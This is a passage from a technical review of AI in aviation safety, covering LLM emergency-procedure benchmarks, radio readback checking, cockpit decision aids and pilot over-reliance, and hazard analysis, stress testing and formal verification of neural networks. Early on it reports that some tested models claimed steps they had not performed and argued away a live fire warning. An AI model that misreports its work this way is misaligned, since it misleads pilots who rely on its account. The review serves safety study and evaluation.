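Newer models are much better at emergency procedures, but still inconsistent. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in two simulated light aircraft. Each model could read instruments and operate switches while an imaginary pilot flew. Each model tried every task three times, making 2,628 runs in total. A run succeeded if the model reached every required end state without breaking any of the safety rules taken from the aircraft's handbook.

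The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and the weakest in 12.3%. The researchers did not give the models the handbook's emergency procedures, which a real assistant would probably have, so these rates may be too low. They will also go out of date quickly.

In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A pilot who had seen an assistant handle an engine failure correctly could not count on it doing so again. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the most important results but left other required items undone. Some models also reported steps they had not carried out.

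Yuan and colleagues then reviewed all 557 failed runs of four models. In one run, a model's output dismissed an active warning of an electrical fire as probably left over from a fire that was already out. A busy pilot might well accept that explanation.

The strongest of the four models had 114 failed items with no stated reason, against 526 for the weakest. The number of failed items that came with a reason varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. Reasons therefore accompanied about a fifth of the weakest model's failed items but more than half of the strongest model's. If this pattern holds, better models will leave people with fewer errors to catch, but a larger share of those errors will come with an argument supporting them.

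Some reasons recurred across models because they made sense as general knowledge, but they were wrong for the particular aircraft, like the flap setting at Telluride. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks from the scenarios where such reasons were concentrated, compared with 80% on a comparison set.

### Misheard callsigns and lost conditions

Controllers give most instructions by radio, and the pilot reads the important parts back so that the controller can catch a mistake. Software that follows these exchanges has to turn sound into words, pick out the callsign, command and value, and compare the two sides. Researchers usually measure the first step by the word error rate:

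WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of words actually spoken.

Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, adapted a language model that takes audio as input. Its word error rate was 1.2% on simulated controller speech but 16.7% on real radio recordings of Czech-accented speakers, or about two errors in a 12-word clearance. Some errors, such as an extra "the", are harmless, but one wrong digit can send an aircraft to a level that another aircraft is using. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports similar rates of 15% and 20% for a speech recogniser on two sets of recordings. Many of the errors were in long callsigns and place names.

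Chung tested the second step on written transcripts, so mishearing could not cause errors. The model extracted every callsign, command and value correctly in 21 of 56 samples. Chung attributes much of this low score to inconsistent labels. For example, "one four knots" was marked wrong because the label read "at one four knots". The true error rate is therefore unclear. For readback checking as a whole, Chung cites an earlier comparison by Pilmannová, in which people were right 95.6% of the time and an automated system 59.9%.

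Language models can also catch mistakes that other software misses. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), the pilot of CCA 118 read back heading 330 as 30 and gave the callsign as CCA 1118. One part of the monitoring system accepted the readback, but the system's language model correctly rejected it.

Average error rates hide which mistakes are dangerous. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, gave each item in an instruction a weight, based on ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. For a single command, their score is approximately

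score ≈ 0.00001ᵘ

where u is the weighted share of required items that the model got wrong. Naming the wrong controller to contact gives u = 0.08 and a score of about 0.4. Changing flight level 240 to 250 gives u = 0.32 and a score of about 0.02.

The researchers tested eight models on 500 written instructions. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure but recovered every action and required detail in only 44% of instructions. Models often lost the conditions attached to a clearance. "Climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" shares most of its words with "climb to flight level 350", but a pilot given the first instruction must wait until passing the point called RIVER before climbing. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding rules and worked examples raised the share of conditions that four models recovered exactly from an average of 19% to 54%.

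In a second test, models judged the danger of 1,000 constructed readbacks, of which 700 contained errors. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 459 cases, about two-thirds of the faulty readbacks. A fuller prompt cut this to 49. Llama 3.1 8B underrated the danger in only 31 cases with the basic prompt, but it gave the right danger level in 24% of cases, so it presumably overrated most of the rest.

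Overrating matters because most real readbacks are correct. As an invented example, suppose one readback in 100 contains an error, and a monitor catches 95% of errors but also flags 5% of correct readbacks. In 10,000 readbacks, it would raise 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. About five in six alarms would be false, and controllers would soon ignore the monitor.

### Decision aids for the cockpit

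FOR-DEC AI, the cockpit aid among the finalists at EASA's AI Days in September 2026, is named after a routine that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Its developer wants crews to be able to trace the reasoning behind what it shows them. According to Ryan, the ten finalists came from 50 submissions and conference attendees voted for the winners, so being a finalist is not evidence that a tool is safe. The other finalists included tools for analysing safety reports and for helping certification engineers, who have more time to check an answer than a crew does.

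Researchers have tested another assistant, AIR-DA, with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator. Collins Aerospace developed it with Boeing to follow instructions from air traffic control during taxi and take-off, support decisions in the cruise and help prepare for landing. In autumn 2025, each pilot flew the three phases with and without it while eye trackers recorded where they looked. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the EU's research-results service CORDIS, reported that the team was still evaluating the data. One aim was to find out how far such an assistant could support flights with only one pilot at the controls, where no second pilot would be there to question its output.

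### Pilots with a flawed recommendation

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested what pilots do when an aid leaves out something important. In a simulator, 32 professional pilots chose diversion airports using a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel data. One group of eight had only the table. A second group also got up to three recommended airports in an emergency. A third got the table and coloured hints about possible problems, starting in normal flight, and a fourth got the table, hints and recommendations.

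In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking into account the many other Hamburg-bound aircraft that would also divert there. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only what was in the table.

| Aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
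| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table is statistically significant (p = 0.02), and its size is very uncertain because each group had eight pilots. The aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of a learned function, so the result is about how pilots respond to advice in general. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both worked out their own options.

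Recommendations didn't always save time either. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Pilots with recommendations alone took about as long as those with only the table, because they had to check the advice. Pilots who had also seen hints earlier in the flight decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

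Studies outside aviation disagree about how common over-reliance is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, and the evidence for it was weaker among experts doing realistic tasks. Many participants in the other studies had little reason to check the advice carefully. Pilots have a strong reason to check but may not have time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

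### Whether explanations help

An explanation can make people more willing to follow good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) showed 21 expert and student controllers solutions to traffic conflicts that a program had computed. Adding a heatmap of the alternatives the program had explored lowered the controllers' workload and made them more willing to use the tool, but a convincing display of a bad solution might have the same effects.

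*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside aviation, measured both effects. The share of good decisions was

pF + (1 − p)O

where p is the share of advice that was correct, F the share of correct advice that people followed, and O the share of wrong advice that they overrode. Here p was 0.75. With more detailed advice and explanations, F rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but O fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The total still improved, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was correct.

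For every 100 decisions, people with the richer display followed 7.2 more pieces of good advice and 2.1 more pieces of bad advice. The richer display is therefore worse overall if accepting bad advice does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. The ratio can be much higher in aviation, because a crew that accepts an unsuitable diversion airport may lose the aircraft, while a crew that rejects a good one may lose only some time and fuel.

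Telling people in advance which factors an aid uses may work better. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students avoid collisions between simulated ships with an aid that was right 87.5% of the time. Students who had learned which factors it used followed it more often, and steered more safely, than students in an earlier study. The aid had also changed between the two studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit.

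Zhang and colleagues' pilots also wanted to know what the aid took into account. Seventeen of the 32 asked questions such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve, while only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched the software agents Hawk and Falcon with a display showing which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They could see that Hawk was too cautious about an aircraft that was catching up with another at only 12 knots. Hawk follows written rules, and it would be harder to show reliably what influenced a neural network's output.

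Even accurate highlights can mislead. Zhang and colleagues' aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots judged the runway safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had drawn their attention towards Hanover.

### Tool or teammate

The FAA wants people to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, not as a human. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the methods by which crew members share work and question each other's decisions. The FAA is concerned that crews will expect AI to malfunction the way humans do, and it also wants to keep responsibility clear. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves to the system's designer, and describing the software as a crew member obscures this.

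EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) uses the term "human-AI teaming" for Level 2 systems, which make decisions under human oversight, and gives guidance on how people should interact with them. Although the two regulators use different terms, both expect a human to understand and supervise the system. They differ over whether teamwork is a useful model for designing it.

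Pilots' associations want stricter limits. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) jointly say that AI should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. They want the pilot to make the choice and to be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output. They also reject "black box" systems whose processing nobody can trace. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks in safety roles.

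None of the experiments gave the same aid to two groups under the names "copilot" and "tool", so they don't settle the argument about which word to use. They support the FAA's concern about malfunctions. The assistant at Telluride gave the flap setting for a different kind of aircraft, even though the manual was in its document collection. A human copilot who had just looked up the setting in the handbook would be unlikely to make that mistake. The experiments also support EASA's decision to write guidance on interaction, because pilots' decisions changed with the form and timing of the help they got.

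The associations' proposals would not be enough on their own. Zhang and colleagues' aid offered several options, highlighted possible problems and left the choice to the pilot, but six of the eight pilots who received its recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Showing students the system's confidence did not help in Pharmer and colleagues' study either.

One pilot in the diversion study suggested borrowing a habit from good crews, in which the captain waits for the first officer's opinion before giving their own. An aid could likewise withhold its recommendation until the crew had made a first choice, without being treated as a teammate. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they cite studies in which a similar delay reduced over-reliance, though users disliked waiting. In an emergency, the crew would have to make that first choice without the aid's recommendation.

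## Describing unexpected behaviour for a hazard analysis

A hazard assessment usually sorts failures into loss of function, where the equipment gives no output, and malfunction, where it gives a wrong one. Analysts then ask whether the crew or another system would detect the malfunction. These categories are enough to assign a severity class, but they don't show when a learned function will go wrong or whether its errors will be isolated or consecutive.

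Pai analysed an emergency braking system for aircraft. While the aircraft taxis, a camera feeds images to a neural network trained to detect "No Entry" signs. Ordinary software alerts the crew if the network detects a sign in at least 6 of 12 images. An earlier safety assessment had treated a missing alert as a loss of function. Pai reclassified it as a malfunction, because the network can miss a sign while every part of the system is running normally. A missed sign looks the same to the crew as a taxiway without one.

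The safety objective allows the system to miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Suppose the network misses a sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, it will miss the sign in 7 or more of 12 images about 5 times in 100,000, which is well within the limit.

But the misses are not independent. The network has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction time and the braking distance use up about 66 of those metres. The aircraft covers the other 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, during which the light, the fog and the dirt on the sign hardly change. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign in all 12 images or in none. The system then misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit, although the error rate per image is unchanged.

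Pai acknowledges that successive images are related. The independence assumption is only for setting the requirements, and developers have to verify the system with realistic image sequences. A developer who tested single images and confirmed the 10% figure would not find the problem.

### The FAA's research on aberrant behaviour

Analysts normally identify hazards by brainstorming and by drawing on experience with similar systems. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a paper for the US Department of Transportation, points out that there is little such experience with AI, so it recommends systematic methods.

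A catalogue of known misbehaviour would also help. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA proposed to collect the types of "aberrant or unexpected behavior" of learned systems by the end of 2025, so that designers could allow for them. It proposed this because it considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity means that anything a system does beyond its intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. Web searches in early December 2026 found no results from this work, though they may have missed some.

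Designers currently have to assemble their own scheme for describing unexpected behaviour, although some related work exists. Paul and colleagues, writing for the FAA, named robustness failures and out-of-distribution inputs as failure conditions of their runway network, and noted that their list was not exhaustive. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses verification methods and ways to reduce risk, and recommends new AI-specific standards. SAE International issued a taxonomy of AI in aviation in December 2024, but it introduces the technologies without offering safety considerations.

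### Cause, trigger, symptom and effect

The side marking at Grant County can illustrate the options. In that simulation, the aircraft steered towards a painted strip and left the runway.

A developer would want to classify the error by cause: a gap in the data, a poor training choice, a limitation of the model, or a difference between training and deployment. Here the cause was presumably the data. Knowing the cause helps the developer correct the error, but it is often the last thing anyone learns. For example, it is still unclear how many of the ACAS Xu prototype's collisions came from compressing the table.

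Experts may also disagree about how to group causes. Paul and colleagues list robustness failures separately from out-of-distribution inputs. Pai attributes both mainly to an inadequate description of the operating conditions, much as engineers treat poor robustness in conventional software as a fault in its requirements.

The trigger is easier to establish. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip, the aircraft stayed on the runway. A tester can use a trigger to reproduce an error, and an operator may be able to avoid it.

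Someone designing a monitor needs to know the symptom, here an offset measured from the wrong stripe. The monitor may be able to catch it whatever its cause. A safety analyst needs to know the effect on the aircraft, in this case leaving the runway, because the effect determines the severity class.

Yu and colleagues' method connects several of these in a table of causes, hazards and the harms that could follow. For a function that detects objects, the hazards are that the vehicle avoids objects that aren't there or hits objects it didn't detect. These hazards are close to symptoms, and the harms are effects. The example table covers cars and trains as well as aircraft, so its entries are much less specific than an aircraft designer would need. For example, it gives the same harms, "crash, stop of service, adverse navigation", for errors in detecting objects and errors in locating the vehicle.

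### System-theoretic and bow-tie analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the actions that control a system instead of from failed parts. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in a 2018 handbook. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they examine every control action for four ways it could be unsafe and look for scenarios that could lead to each.

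The errors of the learned avoidance functions described earlier fit these four categories well:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Boeing's network did not turn the aircraft away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The ACAS Xu prototype turned an aircraft back into the path of an intruder behind it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A slow aircraft started its turn too late to escape a fast intruder |
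| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The prototype ended a left turn and ordered a right turn seconds before a collision |

An analyst could have written general versions of all four before anyone trained a network, because they follow from the job of avoiding other aircraft. The scenarios are harder to write, because an analyst can record that some inputs might make a network command the wrong turn but needs tests or a solver to find which ones.

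STPA also treats pilots and air traffic controllers as part of the control system. The SafeTeam Consortium suggests it for cockpit and air traffic automation because it can reveal hazards in the interaction between people and machines. In the diversion to Hanover, for example, a diagram of the feedback paths would have shown that the aid received no information about the other traffic heading there.

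A bow-tie diagram is better suited to an error that analysts already know about. For the side marking, the threat would be the painted strip, the hazardous event the aircraft steering away from the centreline, and the consequence a runway excursion. A second camera could be a barrier between the threat and the event. Analysts can also record "escalation factors", which are reasons a barrier might not work. For example, the same strip may mislead the second camera because it uses the same network.

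The objection to bow-ties raised at the consortium's workshop is a good reason not to rely on them for finding unexpected behaviour. The objection matters less when engineers only want to show colleagues how the barriers against one known error could fail.

Two other methods on the consortium's list handle variation better. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from how work normally goes right and examines how small changes in data, outputs and people's actions could combine into a hazard. A Bayesian network attaches probabilities to the links between events, such as a wet camera lens and a wrong offset, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

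### A description with seven fields

The description below combines these approaches, and none of the works cited here proposes it as a whole. Each entry covers one unexpected mode, meaning a recurring kind of error whose instances share a trigger and a symptom.

- **Trigger region:** the part of the ODD in which the error occurs, such as a range of positions in a certain light.
- **Symptom:** what is wrong with the output. It may be missing, late, frozen, reversed or shifted to one side.
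- **Size and duration:** how large the error is and how long it lasts. In Pai's braking system, missing 3 of the 12 images is harmless, but missing 7 suppresses the alert.
- **Repeatability:** whether the error returns when the conditions do.
- **Visibility:** whether a monitor or a person could notice the error in time to act.
- **Correlation across copies:** whether other copies of the function, on the same aircraft or on others, would go wrong at the same moment.
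- **Severity:** the class from the hazard assessment. It can differ between flight phases, and Paul and colleagues start a new line in their worksheet when it does.

The next table has entries for a perception error (the side marking) and a controller error (the reversed turn in the ACAS Xu prototype). The second column shows what an analyst could have written before any tests.

| Field | Before testing | Side marking | Reversed turn |
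|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger region | Blank | Bright strip on the right, about 110 metres along the runway, in morning light | Intruder directly behind |
| Symptom | General types only, such as "wrong offset" or "wrong turn" | Offset measured from the strip | Advice changes from weak left to strong right |
| Size and duration | Blank | Enough to take the aircraft over 10 metres from the centreline; continues while the strip is in view | From 1.5 degrees per second left to 3 degrees per second right, a few seconds before collision |
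| Repeatability | Exact for identical inputs, otherwise blank | Returns in the morning from the same starting point, but not at night or with the strip covered | Returns when researchers replay the encounter |
| Visibility | Partly known from the design of displays and monitors | The offset looks plausible, but a pilot could see the aircraft drift | Each instruction looks normal alone; comparing successive ones shows the reversal |
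| Correlation across copies | Certain for identical weights and inputs, otherwise blank | Unknown for cameras mounted elsewhere | Unknown if both aircraft carry the system |
| Severity | Known | Catastrophic just after touchdown, probably lower at taxi speed | Catastrophic if either aircraft carries people |

Before testing, the severity field is complete because severity depends on the function's job. The fields for trigger region, size and duration are empty because they depend on the weights. Correlation is still partly unknown after testing, because Chakraborty and Bansal used only one camera, on the right wing, and Bak and Tran's intruder flew straight and had no system of its own.

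When a field is blank, analysts should assume the worst case. If they don't know the trigger region, they should assume the error can occur anywhere in the ODD. If they don't know how long it lasts, they should assume it continues until something stops it. If they don't know the correlation, they should assume all copies fail together. These assumptions are harsh, and for Pai's braking system they raise the figure from 5 missed signs in 100,000 to one in ten. But a developer can replace each assumption with test results, and the entry shows which tests would make the most difference.

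The description has no field for probability. Yu and colleagues think AI, unlike conventional software, can have a failure probability, because its performance is statistical. But they expect many hazards to come from situations the developers did not consider in training, which makes the probability hard to calculate. The rate would also vary between operators, as with night landings.

### The problem of unknown modes

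A list of known modes omits any that have not been discovered, and those may be the most dangerous. A team that listed darkness, rain, fog and glare as triggers would have missed the side marking, because it caused the network to err in clear morning light.

Collecting more examples helps only up to a point. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched 20 years of literature for "defeaters", doubts that undermine a safety argument. One of their examples is a drone operator relying on a learned wind model whose training data left out the wind patterns around tall buildings. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, based on six safety arguments from ten papers. They acknowledge that relying on existing literature may reinforce known patterns and overlook new risks. An FAA catalogue would have the same weakness, since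 it could contain only behaviour that someone had already noticed.

The reply to this objection is that engineers can sometimes limit what an error does without knowing its cause. A function that steers an aircraft along a runway can go wrong for countless reasons, but all of them reach the aircraft through the steering command. Suppose conventional software limits the aircraft's sideways speed to 0.5 metres per second. A separate position sensor detects when the aircraft is 4 metres from the centreline, and a backup takes over within three seconds. The aircraft can then get no further than

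4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 metres

from the centreline before the backup takes control. With these invented numbers, it stays within the 10-metre limit whether the network was misled by paint, by fog or by something nobody has thought of.

The bound depends on the limiter, the sensor and the backup all working, and engineers can examine these with conventional methods if none of them is learned. In a strong gust, however, the aircraft might need to move sideways faster than the limiter allows. More generally, the FAA lists as an open research question whether designers can describe the operating environment well enough, and set requirements and limits tight enough, to make the whole system safe.

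Limits on the output do not help when a normal output is wrong. The braking system normally gives no alert, so no limit can catch a missed sign. A language model's answer has no numerical range to restrict, and a wrong flap setting is as short and plausible as the right one.

In such cases, designers can limit the function's role instead. Yu and colleagues suggest giving AI less responsibility to reduce severity, and simplifying the conditions it works in to reduce the probability of failure. The braking system has less responsibility because pilots still look for the signs themselves, so the assessment classes a missing alert as minor. To simplify the conditions, an operator could use a learned function only at airports where developers have collected training data. This would remove many unfamiliar inputs, but new paint or building work can still appear there.

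Neither approach suits collision avoidance well. The function has to act in emergencies, when there may be no time for a person to check its advice. It also has no control over which aircraft it meets. A strong right turn may be the only way to avoid a collision in one encounter but cause a collision in another, so a fixed limit on turns would block some correct turns as well as incorrect ones. Developers therefore have to search for the trigger regions.

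## Searching for unexpected behaviour and estimating its rate

A developer looking for trigger regions can spread tests across the ODD, train a program to steer a simulator towards failures, use a solver to prove or refute statements about the network, or examine the network's internal activity. Any of these methods can find a failure, but only a proof can rule one out, and only for the specified property and inputs. Safety engineers also need to know how often failures will occur, which is a separate and often harder problem.

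### Covering the operational design domain

To measure coverage, engineers list the ODD's parameters, divide each parameter's range into bins, and count how many combinations of bins contain at least one test. This gives the percentage of combinations tested and a list of those untested.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose a runway camera's ODD has ten parameters with ten bins each. Ten well-chosen tests can cover every bin of every parameter, but covering every pair of bins from different parameters takes at least 100, and covering every combination of all ten parameters takes 10 billion. The side marking at Grant County caused network errors only at certain positions along the runway, on one side of it and in good light, so tests that covered every pair could still have missed the errors.

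EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD. Stefani and colleagues counted the situations those data would have to cover for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises climbs and descents. They described each situation by the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. The intruder always flew level in their scenarios, and they left the previous advisory out of the count, which reduced the total to 192,000.

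They then removed situations that they considered unable to end in a near-collision. If the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, the largest height difference that still matters τ seconds before closest approach is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

where 1,500 feet is the edge of the ODD and 100 feet is the vertical limit for a near-collision. Ten seconds before closest approach, for example, only differences up to 633 feet count. They also removed situations in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, of which 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations covered only 2,001, or 2.6%.

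Stefani and colleagues regard these reductions as conservative, but the reductions could hide the behaviour that testers are looking for. When an aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder, the ACAS Xu prototype turned it back into the intruder's path. A vertical system could make a similar mistake in a situation that this method removes. The previous advisory also mattered in ACAS Xu, because it determined which network gave the next one.

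No coverage figure accounts for parameters missing from the list, such as painted strips. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that experts often describe an ODD incompletely, especially where parameters depend on one another, as landing speed depends on the weather. They propose to build the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded point i gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine as

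α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and a condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. Two recorded points that each contribute 0.5 give 0.75. This can capture relationships that experts would struggle to write down, but only among parameters that somebody recorded.

### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful flights. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search program that learns which disturbances lead to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it.

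The method needs a simulator, a probability model of everything that varies (such as wind or the other pilot's manoeuvres), a definition of failure, and preferably a measure of how close each run came to failing. At every step the search program chooses a disturbance x in the current situation s and receives a reward:

- log p(x | s) for each step, so that unlikely disturbances cost more
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
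- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the program learns to find the most likely path to a failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. For example, a pilot can always swerve into another aircraft at the last moment, and no avoidance equipment could prevent the collision.

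Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. They had picked starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In one case, the equipment issued a pilot an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began the climb from below the other aircraft, and the equipment reversed the instruction too late.

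In some other cases, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice and then complied. Real pilots rarely do this, so these cases partly reflect a weakness in the pilot model. A search program finds failures caused by an unrealistic simulator as readily as those caused by a faulty avoidance system, so people have to sort the results.

The program needs no access to the internals of the system it tests, so engineers can use it equally well on tables, hand-written code or a neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied it to route predictions and found a predicted turn that ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers its use for ships.

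Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the search when one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. After retraining a network, a developer could use it to look for situations that the old network handled and the new one doesn't.

When a search finds no failure, the developer can't tell whether none was possible or the program overlooked one.

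### Proving a property of a network

For formal verification, an engineer gives a solver the network, a region of inputs and a statement about the outputs. One of the properties in *Reluplex* was that an ACAS Xu network should never advise "no turn" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The input region X was:

- distance ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- bearing θ to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead
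- relative heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians, so that the aircraft point almost directly at each other
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second and intruder speed of at least 960

The option with the lowest score, y, becomes the advice, so the property is

for every input in X: min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_no turn

The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X for which no other option scores lower than "no turn". If it returns "unsat", no such input exists and the property holds at every point in the region. Testing could not show this, because the region contains infinitely many points. If it returns "sat", it supplies five input values that violate the property, and an engineer can run the network on them to confirm the error. The solver may also run out of time before returning either result.

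A tiny network shows how the proof works. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the network calculate

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. Each term can reach 0.5, so a quick estimate puts y at no more than 1.0, which is too high to prove the limit. The solver then splits the range at x = 0.5. In each half, one term is always zero, so y is at most 0.5 and the property holds. Larger networks need many more splits. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons that can each be on or off, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Solvers are practical only because good estimates let them skip nearly all of these.

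Engineers also have to think of the property to check. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the uncontroversial example that a network should always advise an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. In a crossing encounter where left and right both look reasonable, an engineer may have no property to write down, although the network could still make a fatal choice.

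### The size of network that solvers can handle

Developers of verification tools compare them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the July 2026 round, in which 13 tools took part. These are some of the networks they had to check:

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Checks |
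|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Two sets of image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 to 9,408 | 400 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check, some of which originally took days. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. It left 209 unsettled, so it settled at least 191 of the 400 checks on the two sets of image classifiers. Current tools can therefore prove or refute some properties of networks with a few million parameters. VGG-16 had too few checks to tell from the total whether the tool settled any of them.

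The properties checked for image networks are usually much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. A typical one is that a classifier's answer stays correct if every pixel of one particular photograph changes by less than 1% of the brightness range. A proof of this doesn't extend to other photographs. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly but was provably correct under pixel changes this small for only 66.0%.

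The taxiing benchmark avoids this by joining the controller to a second network that generates runway images. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading and two numbers that vary the scene's appearance. A single proof can then cover a range of positions, but only for images that the generator can produce. For example, the proof does not cover images with a strip at the side of the runway if the generator never draws one.

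Solvers can have bugs too. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an "unsat" answer is harder to confirm. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 checks. Stanley Bak, who had earlier analysed the ACAS Xu prototype, built Vibecheck with a colleague in two months, mostly by having Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

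The organisers eventually want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. That would help certification, because a developer would need to trust only the checker. Rounding would remain a problem, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while an aircraft computer rounds its results. Rounding can move an output that is very close to a limit to the other side of it.

### Looking inside the network

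Test coverage can help find unintended behaviour in conventional code but not in a neural network, so researchers look for patterns of neuron activity instead.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool for this, called Prophecy. It records which neurons in a layer of a trained network are on for each of a set of sample inputs. It then fits a decision tree to find patterns of on and off neurons that accompany a particular output. For example, it might find that the estimated offset is to the left whenever neurons 3 and 17 are on and neuron 40 is off. A solver can then try to prove that this rule holds for every input that produces the pattern, not only for the samples.

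Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) applied Prophecy to a network that estimates an aircraft's offset and heading from runway images, and used the patterns to identify image features that accompanied correct and incorrect answers. An engineer could compare these features with the requirements. If the images that matched one pattern shared a painted strip rather than a particular position relative to the centreline, the engineer would have found unintended behaviour before any aircraft veered off the runway.

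This works only if the samples include the strip and a person notices what the images have in common. A pattern may also correspond to a mixture of features that has no simple description. *Towards Detecting Unintended Behaviors in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Späth and Daw, 2024) addresses the same problem. Stefani and colleagues cite it for the point that ordinary sampling leaves large parts of a space with many parameters unexplored. Methods of this kind can suggest where to look for unexpected behaviour, but finding nothing suspicious does not rule it out.

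### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system runs for n hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of such a run is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

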